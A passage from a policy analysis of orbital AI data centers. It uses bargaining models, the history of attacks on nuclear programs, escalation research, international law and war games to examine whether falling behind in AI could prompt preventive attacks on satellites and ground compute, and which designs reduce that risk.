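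The Federation of American Scientists argues that by creating debris, even a government that doesn't rely much on space could alienate partners that do. North Korea depends on China for most of its trade, and China would lose satellites to the same debris. Beijing might therefore restrain Pyongyang even if the risk of debris alone would not. However, a government that expects to be overthrown could threaten an orbit for that reason, and it may no longer worry about its trading partners.

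Debris would be a poor way to stop a reckless AI project. Most of the damage would take years, and the owner might finish the project in months. The attacker could not clear the orbit if the owner agreed to stop, so after firing it would have little left to offer in exchange for restraint. Companies from countries that had nothing to do with the project would have to steer their satellites around the fragments for decades.

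## Whether falling behind in AI gives a state reason to attack early

A government that expects no attack may still want to strike first if it thinks a rival's AI will soon leave it much weaker. In principle, the two could avoid war by agreeing that the rival won't exploit its advantage. But once the rival was strong enough, it could break that promise and nobody could stop it.

### Why a promise may not prevent war

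Political scientists call this a commitment problem. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that because war is costly, there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. One reason they may fight anyway is that the settlement wouldn't last. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Russia could have offered not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks the offer would have been so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth making. In his account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded.

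His model can be put simply. Two states divide a prize worth 1 each year. The rising state proposes a division, and the declining state accepts it or fights. Whoever wins a war keeps the whole prize from then on. The declining state's chance of winning is *p1* this year and *p2* from next year. War costs it *c* a year, and it gives next year's gains a weight of *δ* compared with this year's. Fighting now is worth

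(p1 − c) / (1 − δ).

If it waits, it can have at most the whole prize this year. From next year the rising state will offer it just enough to prevent a war, which is p2 − c a year. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + δ × (p2 − c) / (1 − δ),

and fighting is better when

p1 − δ × p2 > (1 − δ) × (1 + c).

With *δ* at 0.9 and *c* at 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.12. If the state's chance of winning is about to fall from 0.5 to 0.2, the left-hand side is 0.32 and the state fights, because it prefers an even chance of winning now to one good year followed by nothing. If its chance will fall only to 0.45, the left-hand side is 0.095 and the state stays at peace.

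The formula holds only while *p2* is at least as large as *c*, because a state can't give up more than the whole prize in a settlement. With the same starting odds, the state should wait once *c* exceeds 0.4, even if it expects to end up with nothing. A serious risk of nuclear retaliation could easily push the cost of war above that level.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same mechanism behind several kinds of war. Fighting breaks out when power shifts quickly and by more than the two sides would save by staying at peace. The outcome also depends on which side has more bargaining power. In Powell's version the declining state makes the offers, so it keeps whatever a war would have destroyed. If *δ* is again 0.9 and a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the declining state fights only if its chance of winning will drop from 50 percent to below 17 percent. The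 fall to 20 percent that caused war in Fearon's version would not cause war in Powell's. A country that was behind in AI but controlled minerals its rival needed, as China does, might have some of this bargaining power.

### Sudden and gradual decline

If the fall from 0.5 to 0.2 takes six years, at 0.05 a year, the declining state never gains by fighting. The left-hand side is 0.095 in the first year and gets smaller after that. To keep its rival from fighting, the rising state must leave it three quarters of the prize in the first year and slightly less in each of the next five.

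An orbital fleet would grow gradually, since even SpaceX's plans stretch to 2040 and everyone can see the launches. AI might advance more suddenly. A software breakthrough could make an existing constellation far more useful within weeks, leaving a rival no time to negotiate. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, considers the commitment problem especially severe for this technology. States usually keep their promises partly because breaking them costs trade and military cooperation. A country whose superintelligence let it outgrow the rest of the world, or invent weapons nobody could counter, might not mind losing either.

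Powell also describes a slower route to war, in which a state decides that deterring a threat forever would cost more than trying to remove it once. A country that relied on anti-satellite missiles to counter a growing constellation could come to that conclusion, because it would have to buy more missiles every year to keep threatening the same share of the satellites.

### How long a strike would have to delay the rival

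In Fearon's model a war settles the dispute for good. An attack on satellites would only postpone the rival's rise. In the example above, each year of delay saves the declining state 0.3 of the prize, so a delay of *n* years is worth

0.3 × (1 − 0.9^n) / (1 − 0.9).

On the same scale, the state loses 2 from a war, which is equivalent to 0.2 a year with later years counting for less. An attack that led to war would have to delay the rival by more than ten years to be worthwhile. An attack that stayed limited, with a total loss of 0.2, would have to delay it by about eight months. Replacing 300 satellites out of 10,000 might take three weeks, so destroying that many would not delay the rival long enough even if the attack stayed limited.

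Copies of the models and training data on the ground would further shorten the delay caused by the attack, and the engineers would still have what they had learned about building better models.

To stop a rival's AI project, then, an attacker would have to destroy computers on the ground too, and there it would be working against rapid growth. Suppose a country's computing power doubles every year as companies install more and better chips. If an attack destroys a share *f* of it, and new data centers keep opening on schedule, the country will be back where it was after

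log₂(1 + f) years.

That is about seven months if the attack destroys half of the computers, and about eleven months if it destroys nine tenths.

An attack delays a distant goal even less. If a dangerous model needs eight times the computing power the country has today, the country will reach that level in three years without an attack. If it loses nine tenths of its computers today, it will get there only about eight weeks later. Attacks on data centers therefore cause the most delay when the rival has almost reached its goal.

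Attacks on chip plants work best before the plants have made the chips. Few plants make the most advanced chips, and replacing them would take years. But a government has the least evidence of danger that early, so it would find such a drastic attack hard to justify. China would also hurt itself by destroying the plants in Taiwan, because its own companies use chips made there.

The victim could also concentrate its surviving computing power in one project, so an attack could speed up the work it was meant to stop. Suppose the leading AI company had a quarter of the country's computing power and an attack destroyed half of the total. A frightened government might give the company 90 percent of what remained. The company would then have 45 percent of the original total, nearly twice what it had before.

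For these reasons, neither the United States nor China could expect a single wave of attacks to keep the other from having advanced AI. Each would probably have to hit dozens of sites on the territory of a nuclear power and keep hitting new ones. The United States is better placed to try, because its forces can reach more of China than Chinese forces can reach of the United States. Even so, an attack would probably delay the victim by a few years at best, and it would convince the victim that it needed powerful AI to defend itself.

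Orbital compute doesn't much change whether falling behind in AI gives a state reason to attack early. In Forethought's slow case, there would be too little of it in 2031 to be worth a war. In the fast case, most American compute would be in orbit, but it would be spread over more than 800,000 satellites of the size SpaceX plans.

### What a rival could see from outside

A government with a preventive motive would want to know what the satellites were doing. Nobody has shown publicly that an outsider can tell whether a satellite is training a model or running ordinary inference. Both can keep the chips near full power, and the satellite then gives off the same amount of heat.

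On the ground, training can be recognized by its power use, which rises and falls as thousands of chips pause together to exchange results. In orbit, an observer would have to detect this pattern in the temperature of the radiators, and the coolant would smooth it out. If a satellite carried 200 kg of coolant similar to water, and its 120-kilowatt load dropped by a tenth for one second, the coolant would cool by about 0.014 °C. A telescope hundreds of kilometers away would be very unlikely to detect that change.

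Slower patterns are easier to see. Customer demand drops when people sleep, while a training run continues day and night. But an operator would probably fill the quiet hours with other paying work, which would hide the difference.

The best outward sign that satellites are training an AI model may be how they fly. Foreign radars could track a tight cluster like the one Google has sketched for training, but an operator might also use such a cluster to run a model too large for one satellite. Training might also be possible on satellites much farther apart, using methods that exchange results less often. Even a perfect test for training would not detect the inference that automated AI research relies on, which is much of the work that rivals fear most.

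An unreliable warning sign is dangerous when real threats are rare. Suppose one project in twenty is a dash for superintelligence, and the sign appears in 90 percent of dashes and 20 percent of ordinary projects. A government that sees the sign should put the chance of a dash at only 19 percent. In the earlier example, a government would attack satellites once it was more than 20 percent sure, so a slightly more suspicious government would attack even though the project was probably harmless.

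Spies could learn more than observers with telescopes could. Delaney expects China to follow American AI projects closely, because the projects' security probably isn't good enough to keep China out. Inspections would be harder to arrange than spying. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. Inspecting one would therefore expose military and commercial secrets about the other.

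Launches, by contrast, are impossible to hide. A rival can count the satellites and see its chance of disabling the constellation shrinking. At the launch rate that regulators have approved, SpaceX would need about sixteen months to expand a constellation from 1,000 satellites to 10,000, and a given salvo could then destroy only a tenth as large a share of it.

A rival's salvo would remove the same amount of computing power whether it came early or late, and that amount would be tiny compared with what the United States has on the ground. An early attack would make sense only if it stopped later launches, by wrecking the launch sites or scaring off investors and insurers. Otherwise, the rival would have started a fight over very little computing power and left the owner determined to build the rest.

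### What governments did about nuclear programs

The nearest historical parallel is a rival's effort to build a nuclear bomb. The bomb would permanently shift the balance of power, and the sites that could produce it are within reach of an air raid for years beforehand. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons.

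In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear sites or seriously considered it. They found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held attackers back. Decisions to attack depended more on how threatening the other country seemed, and they concluded that a state would accept serious consequences if it was frightened enough. A history of violent conflict between the two countries was strongly associated with attacks, and Fox and colleagues got the same estimate in 2020 when they reran the original data and code. Owners of orbital data centers may therefore be wrong to expect the threat of punishment to restrain a sufficiently frightened government.

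Most of the attacks came during ongoing wars. A review in Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for the public, found only two in peacetime, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Israel had previously fought both countries but had not fought a direct war with Iran. Good Authority offered this as a possible explanation for why two heads of Israel's intelligence service had played down the danger of an Iranian bomb.

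Israel and Iran began attacking each other's territory with missiles and aircraft in 2024. In June 2025, first Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran's nuclear program had worried both governments for more than twenty years, so it seems unlikely that fear of the program alone caused the attacks. The United States and China, by contrast, have not fought each other since the Korean War.

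China's nuclear program is a useful case because nobody attacked it. *Military attacks on nuclear facilities* notes that the Kennedy administration considered a strike before China's first nuclear test. The United States held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Soviet leaders weighed an attack in 1969, during a border conflict, but also held back, although China had only a small arsenal. The Soviet case is closer to the situation in orbit than a raid on Iraq is, because a state that attacked American or Chinese data centers today would also be attacking a nuclear power.

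Successful raids have sometimes made matters worse. The Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, reports that Iraq had not meant to use the Osirak reactor to make plutonium for weapons. Israel's attack on the reactor prompted a far more determined effort to build them, and Iraq was close to having a nuclear weapons capability when the Gulf War interrupted it in 1991. Iraq's program recovered even though the reactor was hard to replace, which suggests that destroying an AI project's satellites may not end the project if its owner mass-produces them.

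Governments have also targeted people. Researchers at Georgia Tech found that at least four countries had captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists from nine national nuclear programs. Engineers on an orbital AI project would be just as vulnerable.

### What leaders would have to believe

The preventive motive would be strong only if leaders expected that AI would improve very quickly and that the first country to reach some threshold would gain a decisive, lasting advantage. They would also have to think that the rival would use this advantage against them, and that an attack could prevent it without consequences they would find unacceptable.

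*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examined three ways in which fear of falling behind in AI could lead to war and judged the probability low in absolute terms. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusion. The newsletter Import AI highlighted the later version's finding that the danger is greatest when leaders expect explosive growth, rapid change and a durable lead for whoever develops advanced AI first. People who warn governments about powerful AI may therefore make an attack more likely, even if their warnings are accurate.

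Some evidence suggests that these beliefs affect decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to build it wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass normal government procedures. However, none of the participants had to risk a real war, so their advice may not reflect what they would recommend in a real crisis.

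Hendrycks and his co-authors hold most of these beliefs, since MAIM depends on them. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage forecasts that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. He warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, expects AI to exceed human ability within a decade and to disrupt war immediately and totally when it does. Zweibelson directs an innovation group at US Space Command, the command that would fight any war in orbit, but wrote in a personal capacity.

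Fearon, whose theory explains why a state might attack, doubts that AI will give a state enough reason to do so. In his chapter of the same RAND collection, he argues that AGI won't let a country disarm a nuclear rival. The country would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once. Thousands of steps would have to go right the first time, with no realistic way to rehearse. Even a perfect missile defense would not be enough, because a desperate enemy could smuggle bombs in. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous for much richer countries.

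If Fearon is right, a nuclear power could protect its survival even against a rival with a large lead in AI, so *p2* would not collapse where survival is at stake. It could still fall on lesser questions such as control of territory, because he accepts that AI might help a country seize land, as in a Chinese attack on Taiwan. He also thinks that a very fast transition could cause panic.

The other contributors also disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks haste causes the danger. Fearon's model partly supports Brundage, because a decline that a state could tolerate over six years may cause a war if it happens in one. Kreps's argument depends on openness, but companies and governments in a hurry have little reason to share their results.

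China may not have a motive to attack early. Karl Mueller suggests that its leaders might prefer to let the Americans get to AGI first, steal or copy the results, and put them to use faster. They might also doubt that the U.S. government could control an AGI built by a private company. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. That skepticism could fade quickly if Chinese spies reported a breakthrough. If the Chinese government then felt it was losing, the threat of an equal loss might not deter it. Mueller notes that the side that is behind may gladly give up a weaker AI industry to cripple a stronger one.

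The leading state might be more tempted to attack early than the one that is behind. Burdette and Demelash think a preventive attack is more likely to come from a state trying to preserve its monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a rival from gaining one. In orbit, that could mean an American attack on a young Chinese constellation. The United States would have more of its own satellites at risk from debris and retaliation, but it might also expect to win. However, it would gain little by destroying the first few hundred Chinese satellites unless it was prepared to keep attacking every replacement.

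## Whether an attack on orbital compute would widen into a larger war

A government thinking of attacking satellites has to guess whether the fighting would stay limited. In the example of the declining state, a limited attack cost 0.2 of a year's prize and a war cost 2. If the attack has a chance *w* of leading to war, its expected cost is

0.2 + 1.8 × w.

If an attack carried no risk of a larger war, it would have to delay the rival by about eight months to be worthwhile. A 10 percent risk raises this to about 15 months, and a 25 percent risk to more than two years. Even a modest risk should therefore discourage a government that recognizes it. The danger comes mainly from governments that underestimate the risk, or that are already at war and have less to lose.

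### Satellites that also serve nuclear forces

In a conventional war, each side would try to disrupt the satellites, radars and radio links that guide the other's forces. Some of this equipment also serves nuclear forces, so an attack meant only to win the conventional fight can also weaken the enemy's nuclear command system. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, who examines this risk in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) and *For Better or for Worse* (2019), calls these "incidental attacks."

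American early-warning satellites, for example, watch for a nuclear attack but also alert defenses against non-nuclear missiles, as Acton explained in War on the Rocks. If China were firing conventional missiles at American bases in the Pacific, it would have an ordinary military reason to blind these satellites. Washington would then be less able to see a nuclear attack coming, and couldn't be sure why China had attacked them.

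For this to lead to nuclear war, the damage would also have to weaken nuclear warning or command noticeably, and leaders would have to conclude that waiting was too dangerous. They might mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear one, or fear losing their own missiles unless they fired them soon. They might also expect to lose the sensors they needed to find and intercept enemy missiles, and decide to strike those missiles while they still could.

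An orbital data center would become part of this problem if the armed forces used it to track missiles or assign interceptors. Acton describes a similar change for Russian early-warning satellites, which may previously have had no role in conventional war. If the United States deployed non-nuclear long-range hypersonic gliders, those satellites would probably be Russia's best means of detecting the launches, giving the United States a reason to attack them. A missile-defense contract could likewise give an enemy a reason to attack a commercial constellation. The enemy might only want to get conventional missiles through, but the country the constellation helped defend could take the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike.

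A large fleet could make the actual loss of warning less likely. In the earlier estimate, processing for 500 tracking satellites needed about as much power as 21 AI1 satellites. If any satellite in a fleet of 1,000 could do this work, an attacker would have to disable almost 980 to leave too little capacity. Acton notes that cost-cutting after the Cold War left American nuclear command with fewer backups, and commercial computing could restore some of them. But the armed forces might allow secret work on only a few specially secured satellites. Even if the warning system kept working, its owner might not know that in the first minutes of an attack.

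In its 2018 nuclear policy review, the United States tried to deter non-nuclear attacks on its nuclear command and warning systems by threatening a possible nuclear response. Acton considers the threat disproportionate and thinks rivals may not believe it. Rivals would have even more reason to doubt it if the targets were orbital data centers that mostly served commercial customers.

### What Russian and Chinese strategists expect

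Russian war plans make a misunderstanding more likely. The Soviet Union built anti-satellite weapons to threaten America's few early-warning satellites, according to Stein, and Russia still treats the destruction of American satellites as part of its plan for nuclear war. An American officer who saw warning satellites fail during a war with Russia would have some reason to expect nuclear missiles next.

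Stein also reviewed articles in Military Thought, a journal affiliated with the Russian defense ministry. In one, several authors describe Starlink and the imaging companies Maxar and Capella Space as resilient networks under Pentagon oversight, and argue that Russia should treat them as primary targets. They suggest using lasers to blind sensors, precision weapons against satellites and control centers, and clouds of interference at altitudes of 5 to 8 km to cut terminals off from satellites. They also propose launching jamming satellites into Starlink's own orbits. They conclude that any foreign satellite system is a potential target because armies can adapt any commercial network to military use. By that standard, a foreign orbital data center would be a potential target even if no army used it. These articles are evidence of what Russian strategists discuss, but they don't establish what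 the Russian government has decided.

Stein expects Golden Dome to increase Russia's interest in nuclear weapons for space, because one explosion could disable both commercial constellations and space-based missile defenses. The explosion would also damage data centers in low orbit, even if Russia had no interest in attacking them.

Fear of an American first strike could push Russia to attack first. *Exploring Factors for U.S.-Russia Crisis Stability in Space* (Tretter, 2025) reports that some Russian analysts suspect the United States of planning to use space for a disarming attack that would leave Russia unable to retaliate. They could see orbital computers that ran a missile shield as part of this plan, since the shield would need to stop only the few Russian missiles that survived an American strike. Russia might attack those computers in what it considered self-defense, and Washington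 might see the attack as the start of a nuclear war.

Tretter also finds that Russian strategists believe they can control escalation, partly by inflicting harm on the enemy. This belief could encourage them to begin with a limited attack. In *Entanglement*, the Russian specialists Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov warn that politicians and military experts, including Russian ones, underestimate the danger of accidental nuclear war because they assume that escalation is always deliberate.

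The evidence that Russia is becoming more willing to take risks in space is mixed. Tretter judges that its tolerance for risk there has stayed roughly the same since 2014, but may be rising as its strategists plan more explicitly for fighting in space. Russia has shown more restraint in space during the war in Ukraine than many people expected, but Tretter thinks it would probably behave differently in a war with NATO. According to the news site Payload, *Countering Russian Escalation in Space* (Klein and Starling Daniels, 2026), a report for the American think tank the Atlantic Council, concludes that Russia may accept damage to its own satellites for strategic gain, and that American resilience might not deter it.

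Chinese military writers also seem more willing to take risks than they were a decade ago. RAND researchers Howard Wang, Gregory Graff and Alexis Dale-Huang concluded this after reviewing authoritative Chinese publications, according to Breaking Defense (2024). SpaceNews reports that they also found a pattern of "worst-case thinking" that often exaggerates the threat from American space systems. Burdette, by contrast, sees a growing preference for limited attacks. Both readings could be right, because an officer who expects a small attack to stay small may be more willing to order one.

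### Accidents that look like attacks

A war could also begin by mistake if satellites failed in a suspicious way during a crisis and their owner acted before learning that nobody had attacked them. In February 2022, a geomagnetic storm brought down 38 of 49 newly launched Starlink satellites, three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. SpaceX explained the loss within days, and nobody blamed Russia. The explanation might have been harder to accept if the satellites had been guiding missile interceptors and the storm had struck as the invasion began.

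How suspicious a failure looks depends heavily on how likely the owner already thought an attack was. Suppose a pattern of failures appears in half of all weeks with an attack and, because of accidents, in 5 percent of weeks without one. If the owner thought an attack in a given week had a 0.1 percent chance, the pattern should raise its estimate to only about 1 percent. If a crisis had already raised the chance to 10 percent, the same pattern should raise it to 53 percent, which is above the 30 percent threshold at which the satellite-dependent state in the earlier example would strike first.

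Identical satellites in an orbital data center could fail from the same flaw. But engineers could compare the failed satellites with thousands of healthy ones, which they can't do when a country loses one of its few large military satellites. A company would own most of this evidence, so the government would need the company's help to interpret it quickly.

Missile warning leaves the least time for such checks. In September 1983, the Soviet warning system reported the launch of five American missiles after its satellites detected sunlight reflected from clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. An AI system processing warning data in orbit could produce a similar false alarm, perhaps because radiation had corrupted its memory. If the system had to assign interceptors within a minute, officers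 might not have time to check whether the warning was real.

### Retaliation on the ground

A government whose satellites were attacked might retaliate against launch sites, ground stations, lasers or data centers on the attacker's territory, because destroying satellites would create debris and the attacker might own few worth destroying. A raid on a missile base would probably kill people, even if the original attack had killed nobody.

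Governments often retaliate against the same kind of target they lost. Hickey, Glick and colleagues (2026), in *In the Line of Fire*, write that after Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5. Iranian news agencies then listed dozens of technology sites in the region as suitable targets. The exchange added a new kind of target to a war already under way.

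The pressure to strike targets on the ground would be greater if the attack were still going on. An owner that had lost a few commercial satellites could wait, since the rest of the constellation would keep working, but one that was losing the computers its missile defense relied on might feel it had to destroy the attacker's remaining weapons within hours. If the attacker were China, this could mean hunting mobile launchers. Analysts think China's anti-satellite missile derives from the DF-21, a ballistic missile that has had both nuclear and conventional versions. American crews might not be able to tell the anti-satellite launchers from those carrying nuclear missiles, and Beijing might think the United States was hunting its nuclear forces.

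The scenarios in a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute paper on space and nuclear risk (SIPRI (2024)) include an anti-satellite test that provokes a conventional response and a war on Earth that spreads to satellites. The second seems more likely for orbital data centers. Neither the United States nor China would have much reason to start a war by attacking commercial computers in orbit, but either might target them once a war over Taiwan had begun.

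### Harm to other countries

The effects of the February 2022 attack on Viasat spread well beyond Ukraine. In Germany, operators lost the satellite link they used to monitor and control about 5,800 wind turbines, though the turbines kept producing electricity. Germany belongs to NATO, but neither it nor the alliance responded with force.

A third country would join a war only if it suffered serious harm, could tell who was responsible, and had the forces and the will to respond. Most countries that lost an AI service for a few days would probably complain and find another supplier. An ally of the United States might respond more strongly if the outage shut down its hospitals or killed people. NATO declared in 2021 that an attack in space could lead its members to invoke their mutual defense clause, but that it would decide case by case.

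Orbital data centers would give more countries a stake in a conflict, because one constellation could serve customers worldwide. Some of those countries might restrain the attacker instead of joining the fight. The Atlantic Council suggests that reassuring Chinese and Indian leaders could help dissuade Russia from aggression in space. China and India might be especially willing to press Moscow if their own companies used the data centers or had satellites nearby.

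A third country could also become involved if its satellites were helping one side. *When the orbital layer is the kill chain*, a 2026 commentary in The Space Review, contends that Iran relied on Chinese navigation satellites during its war with the United States and that images from a Chinese commercial constellation improved its targeting. Nobody has reported an American attack on those satellites. If a neutral country's orbital data centers ran targeting software for one side, the other side could face the same choice between tolerating the help and attacking the property of a country it wasn't fighting.

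### When a commercial satellite is a lawful target

In wartime, armies may attack only military objectives. Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an object qualifies only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but Hickey and colleagues note that the Pentagon's Law of War Manual uses the same language.

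A satellite that selects targets for an army at war would normally meet both conditions, but one that only runs a bank's software would not. The dispute is mainly about satellites that do both kinds of work. Hickey and colleagues explain that cloud companies may use software to separate military from civilian data while keeping both on the same machines. An attacker can argue that those machines contribute to military action. Iran justified its attacks on the Gulf data centers by saying that the American military used them for intelligence analysis and war simulations.

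The second condition may protect satellites in a large constellation. If the operator can move a military job to another satellite within seconds, destroying the first one brings hardly any military advantage. The attacker might argue that the target is the whole constellation. That argument could justify many more attacks, but the attacker would also have to count the civilian harm from all of them. Even against a lawful target, the law forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

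Lawyers disagree about what counts as civilian harm from an attack on orbital compute. Foreseeable deaths in a hospital that lost its computers would count, but it is less clear whether a week without banking would. Debris complicates the judgment because it might destroy civilian satellites years later.

Governments also disagree about whether economic targets are lawful. The United States holds that a military may attack objects that sustain an enemy's ability to fight, such as oil facilities whose exports fund the war, but many other governments and lawyers reject this. Under the American view, orbital data centers that earned enough to help finance a country's war might be lawful targets even if they did no military work. The United States would then find it awkward to object if an enemy used the same reasoning to justify attacking Starmind.

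The Russian authors Stein reviewed treat every foreign satellite system as a potential target. The law considers an object's purpose, which lawyers usually take to mean its intended future use. Almost any computer could be useful to an army, so if usefulness were enough to make one a lawful target, hardly any would be protected.

None of these rules permits a government to start a war. A peacetime attack on a rival's AI satellites would need a separate justification under the United Nations Charter, which allows force in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval. A government that feared what a rival's AI might do in several years would struggle to show that it was defending itself against an armed attack. The rival could then claim self-defense, which might make retaliation easier to justify to its allies.

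### War games

Theories of escalation in space rest on very little experience. *Space Strategic Stability*, a RAND study by Evans, Radin and colleagues (2024), investigated the conventional wisdom and recommended ways for the Space Force to deter and manage escalation. One common belief is that fighting in space would stay there. War games can test whether experienced people behave as this belief predicts, though players may act differently because they know that nobody will die.

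In 2023, the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group, ran a war game set in 2027. In the scenario, India had bought control of three commercial imaging satellites that carried American military equipment. Terrorists based in Pakistan used a Chinese commercial satellite system to guide drones against an Indian air base that housed nuclear-capable aircraft. India tried to temporarily blind a Chinese satellite with a laser but accidentally damaged it. China then damaged one of the Indian satellites, and the other two stopped working after Chinese satellites approached them. The American president ordered a cyberattack that disabled a Chinese satellite, and India fired cruise missiles at suspected terrorist sites in Pakistan.

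Henry Sokolski, who runs the center, concluded in SpaceNews that combat in space can set off combat on Earth. The game only partly supports this, because its first attack was on the ground. Its clearest lesson may be how confusing such a conflict could be, since four nuclear-armed countries struggled to work out what was happening and the cause of one satellite's failure remained unclear.

Lin-Greenberg, Harris and Cebul (2026), in *Corporations in the Crosshairs*, tested attacks on companies more directly, using a wargame about a new crisis over Ukraine in 2030. The 29 players, who included business executives, retired generals and admirals, former diplomats and intelligence officials, formed teams representing Russia, Europe, the United States and private companies. Both cyberattacks and physical attacks on commercial property triggered escalation, contrary to the argument that companies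 are less provocative targets than governments. One game can't show how often this would happen, but it suggests that an attack on orbital data centers could escalate even if they were privately owned.

The Mitchell Institute used a different design in January 2026. *Space Superiority Through the Spectrum of Conflict* (Galbreath, Reeves and Pumroy, 2026) describes how four teams, with more than 50 specialists in total, each judged how serious a series of incidents was and suggested responses. The incidents, spread over 180 imaginary days, began with China moving a disabled European satellite without permission and progressed through jamming, fatal accidents and invasions to a nuclear explosion in low orbit that nobody could trace.

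The teams often said they had too little information to choose a response. They also became more aggressive when they considered Russian, Chinese and Iranian actions together, even though each might have seemed limited on its own. This matters for orbital data centers because a constellation might suffer Russian jamming, a Chinese cyberattack and an ordinary fault in the same week. But the organizers had written the incidents months earlier, so the workshop couldn't show whether a particular American response would have calmed the crisis or made it worse. The institute, which belongs to an association that supports the American air and space forces, recommended more weapons for the Space Force.

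In a war game described by Sokolski (2022), the Chinese side moved ten satellites within reach of those that serve American nuclear command. Several players on that side would have preferred to threaten navigation satellites, which they considered less provocative. An attacker can choose to avoid satellites that serve nuclear command only if it knows what each satellite does, and it might not know which computers in a commercial constellation were working for nuclear forces.

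In a wargame described by the Modern War Institute at West Point, the American military academy, the Chinese side gained an advantage without starting a war. It quietly moved civilian spacecraft into positions from which they could threaten American navigation or communications satellites, and the American side found no workable answer. In March 2026, US Space Command practiced for a possible nuclear explosion in orbit with companies and four allied countries, but Defense One (2026) reports that it did not release the findings.

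### Interference that drew no armed reply

The best evidence against rapid escalation is how much interference governments have already tolerated. Russia hacked Viasat, jammed Starlink and interfered with European satellites without provoking an armed response from NATO. Satellite navigation jamming around the Baltic became so disruptive that Finnair suspended flights to Tartu, Estonia, for a month in 2024. Galbreath and colleagues acknowledge that jamming, laser attacks and cyberattacks are frequent, yet no two countries have fought a sustained exchange in space.

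Governments may have held back partly because these attacks did limited harm. CSIS's *Extending the Battlespace to Space* describes how Starlink kept Ukrainian forces in contact despite Russian jamming and hacking. The delay in publicly blaming Russia for the Viasat attack may also have helped. In a survey experiment, Hedgecock and Sukin's *Responding to Uncertainty* found that an attack's covertness affected escalation more than the weapon used or the damage done. The study measured covertness by how certain people could be about the attacker and when they found out. A cyberattack on an orbital data center might therefore provoke less anger than a missile that did the same damage, because the missile's launch would be visible.

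None of the 161 cyber incidents that researchers counted in the Ukraine war is known to have drawn an armed reply from a country outside it. This record is only limited reassurance, because attackers presumably chose methods they expected others to tolerate. It is weak evidence about attacks that destroy satellites, and it is too short to rule out a small risk from each attack. If the incidents were independent and equally dangerous, a 2 percent risk from each would have left only about a 4 percent chance of no such reply, so the true risk was probably lower. But a risk of half a percent would fit the record fairly well, and over another 161 incidents it would add up to a 55 percent chance of at least one armed reply.

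Tolerating interference with satellites can also mislead an attacker. The specialists at the Mitchell Institute's workshop worried that the United States was getting used to behavior it would have considered highly escalatory ten years earlier. A rival that had disrupted commercial satellites for years without punishment might expect to go unpunished for attacking an orbital data center. If the U.S. armed forces had quietly begun using that data center for missile defense, the attack could provoke a much stronger response than the rival expected.

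## Designs and agreements that would change the incentives

Hardly any orbital data centers exist yet, so their owners can still choose what work to put in orbit, where the satellites fly and who can switch them off. Nadal's *Protect and defend* describes a similar opportunity for Britain, which has few old satellites and so can build a resilient fleet from the start. A useful measure would make the satellites less valuable as targets, reduce the share an attacker could disable, slow an attack, or make each side less afraid that the other is about to strike. Several measures help with one of these goals but hinder another.

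### Backups on the ground

Backup computers on the ground make satellites less valuable as targets. The country in the earlier example has 60 percent of its compute in orbit and needs half of the total for essential work, so losing every satellite would leave it short by a tenth of the total. If the total were 100 gigawatts, another 10 on the ground would close the gap. At Forethought's price for a grid-connected site, that would cost about $376 billion over five years. In peacetime, the reserve could earn money by running jobs that can wait, such as training. Keeping essential work on the ground from the start and sending only postponable jobs to orbit would be far cheaper.

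If one state has a backup for its satellites, both states are safer. When both states in the earlier table depended on their satellites, each had a threshold of 15 percent. If one no longer needs its satellites, it loses less by being struck first and its rival gains less by striking, so both thresholds rise to 30 percent. If both have backups, the thresholds return to 60 percent. These figures don't account for the risk that a government with little to lose in orbit may be more willing to provoke a crisis there.

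Keeping copies of AI models on the ground costs almost nothing. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, and a link of 100 gigabits a second could send it down from orbit in 80 seconds. But a copy on the ground is easier to steal than one in orbit. It would also let a reckless project resume after an attack, which supporters of MAIM would dislike.

### Orbits, altitude and spares

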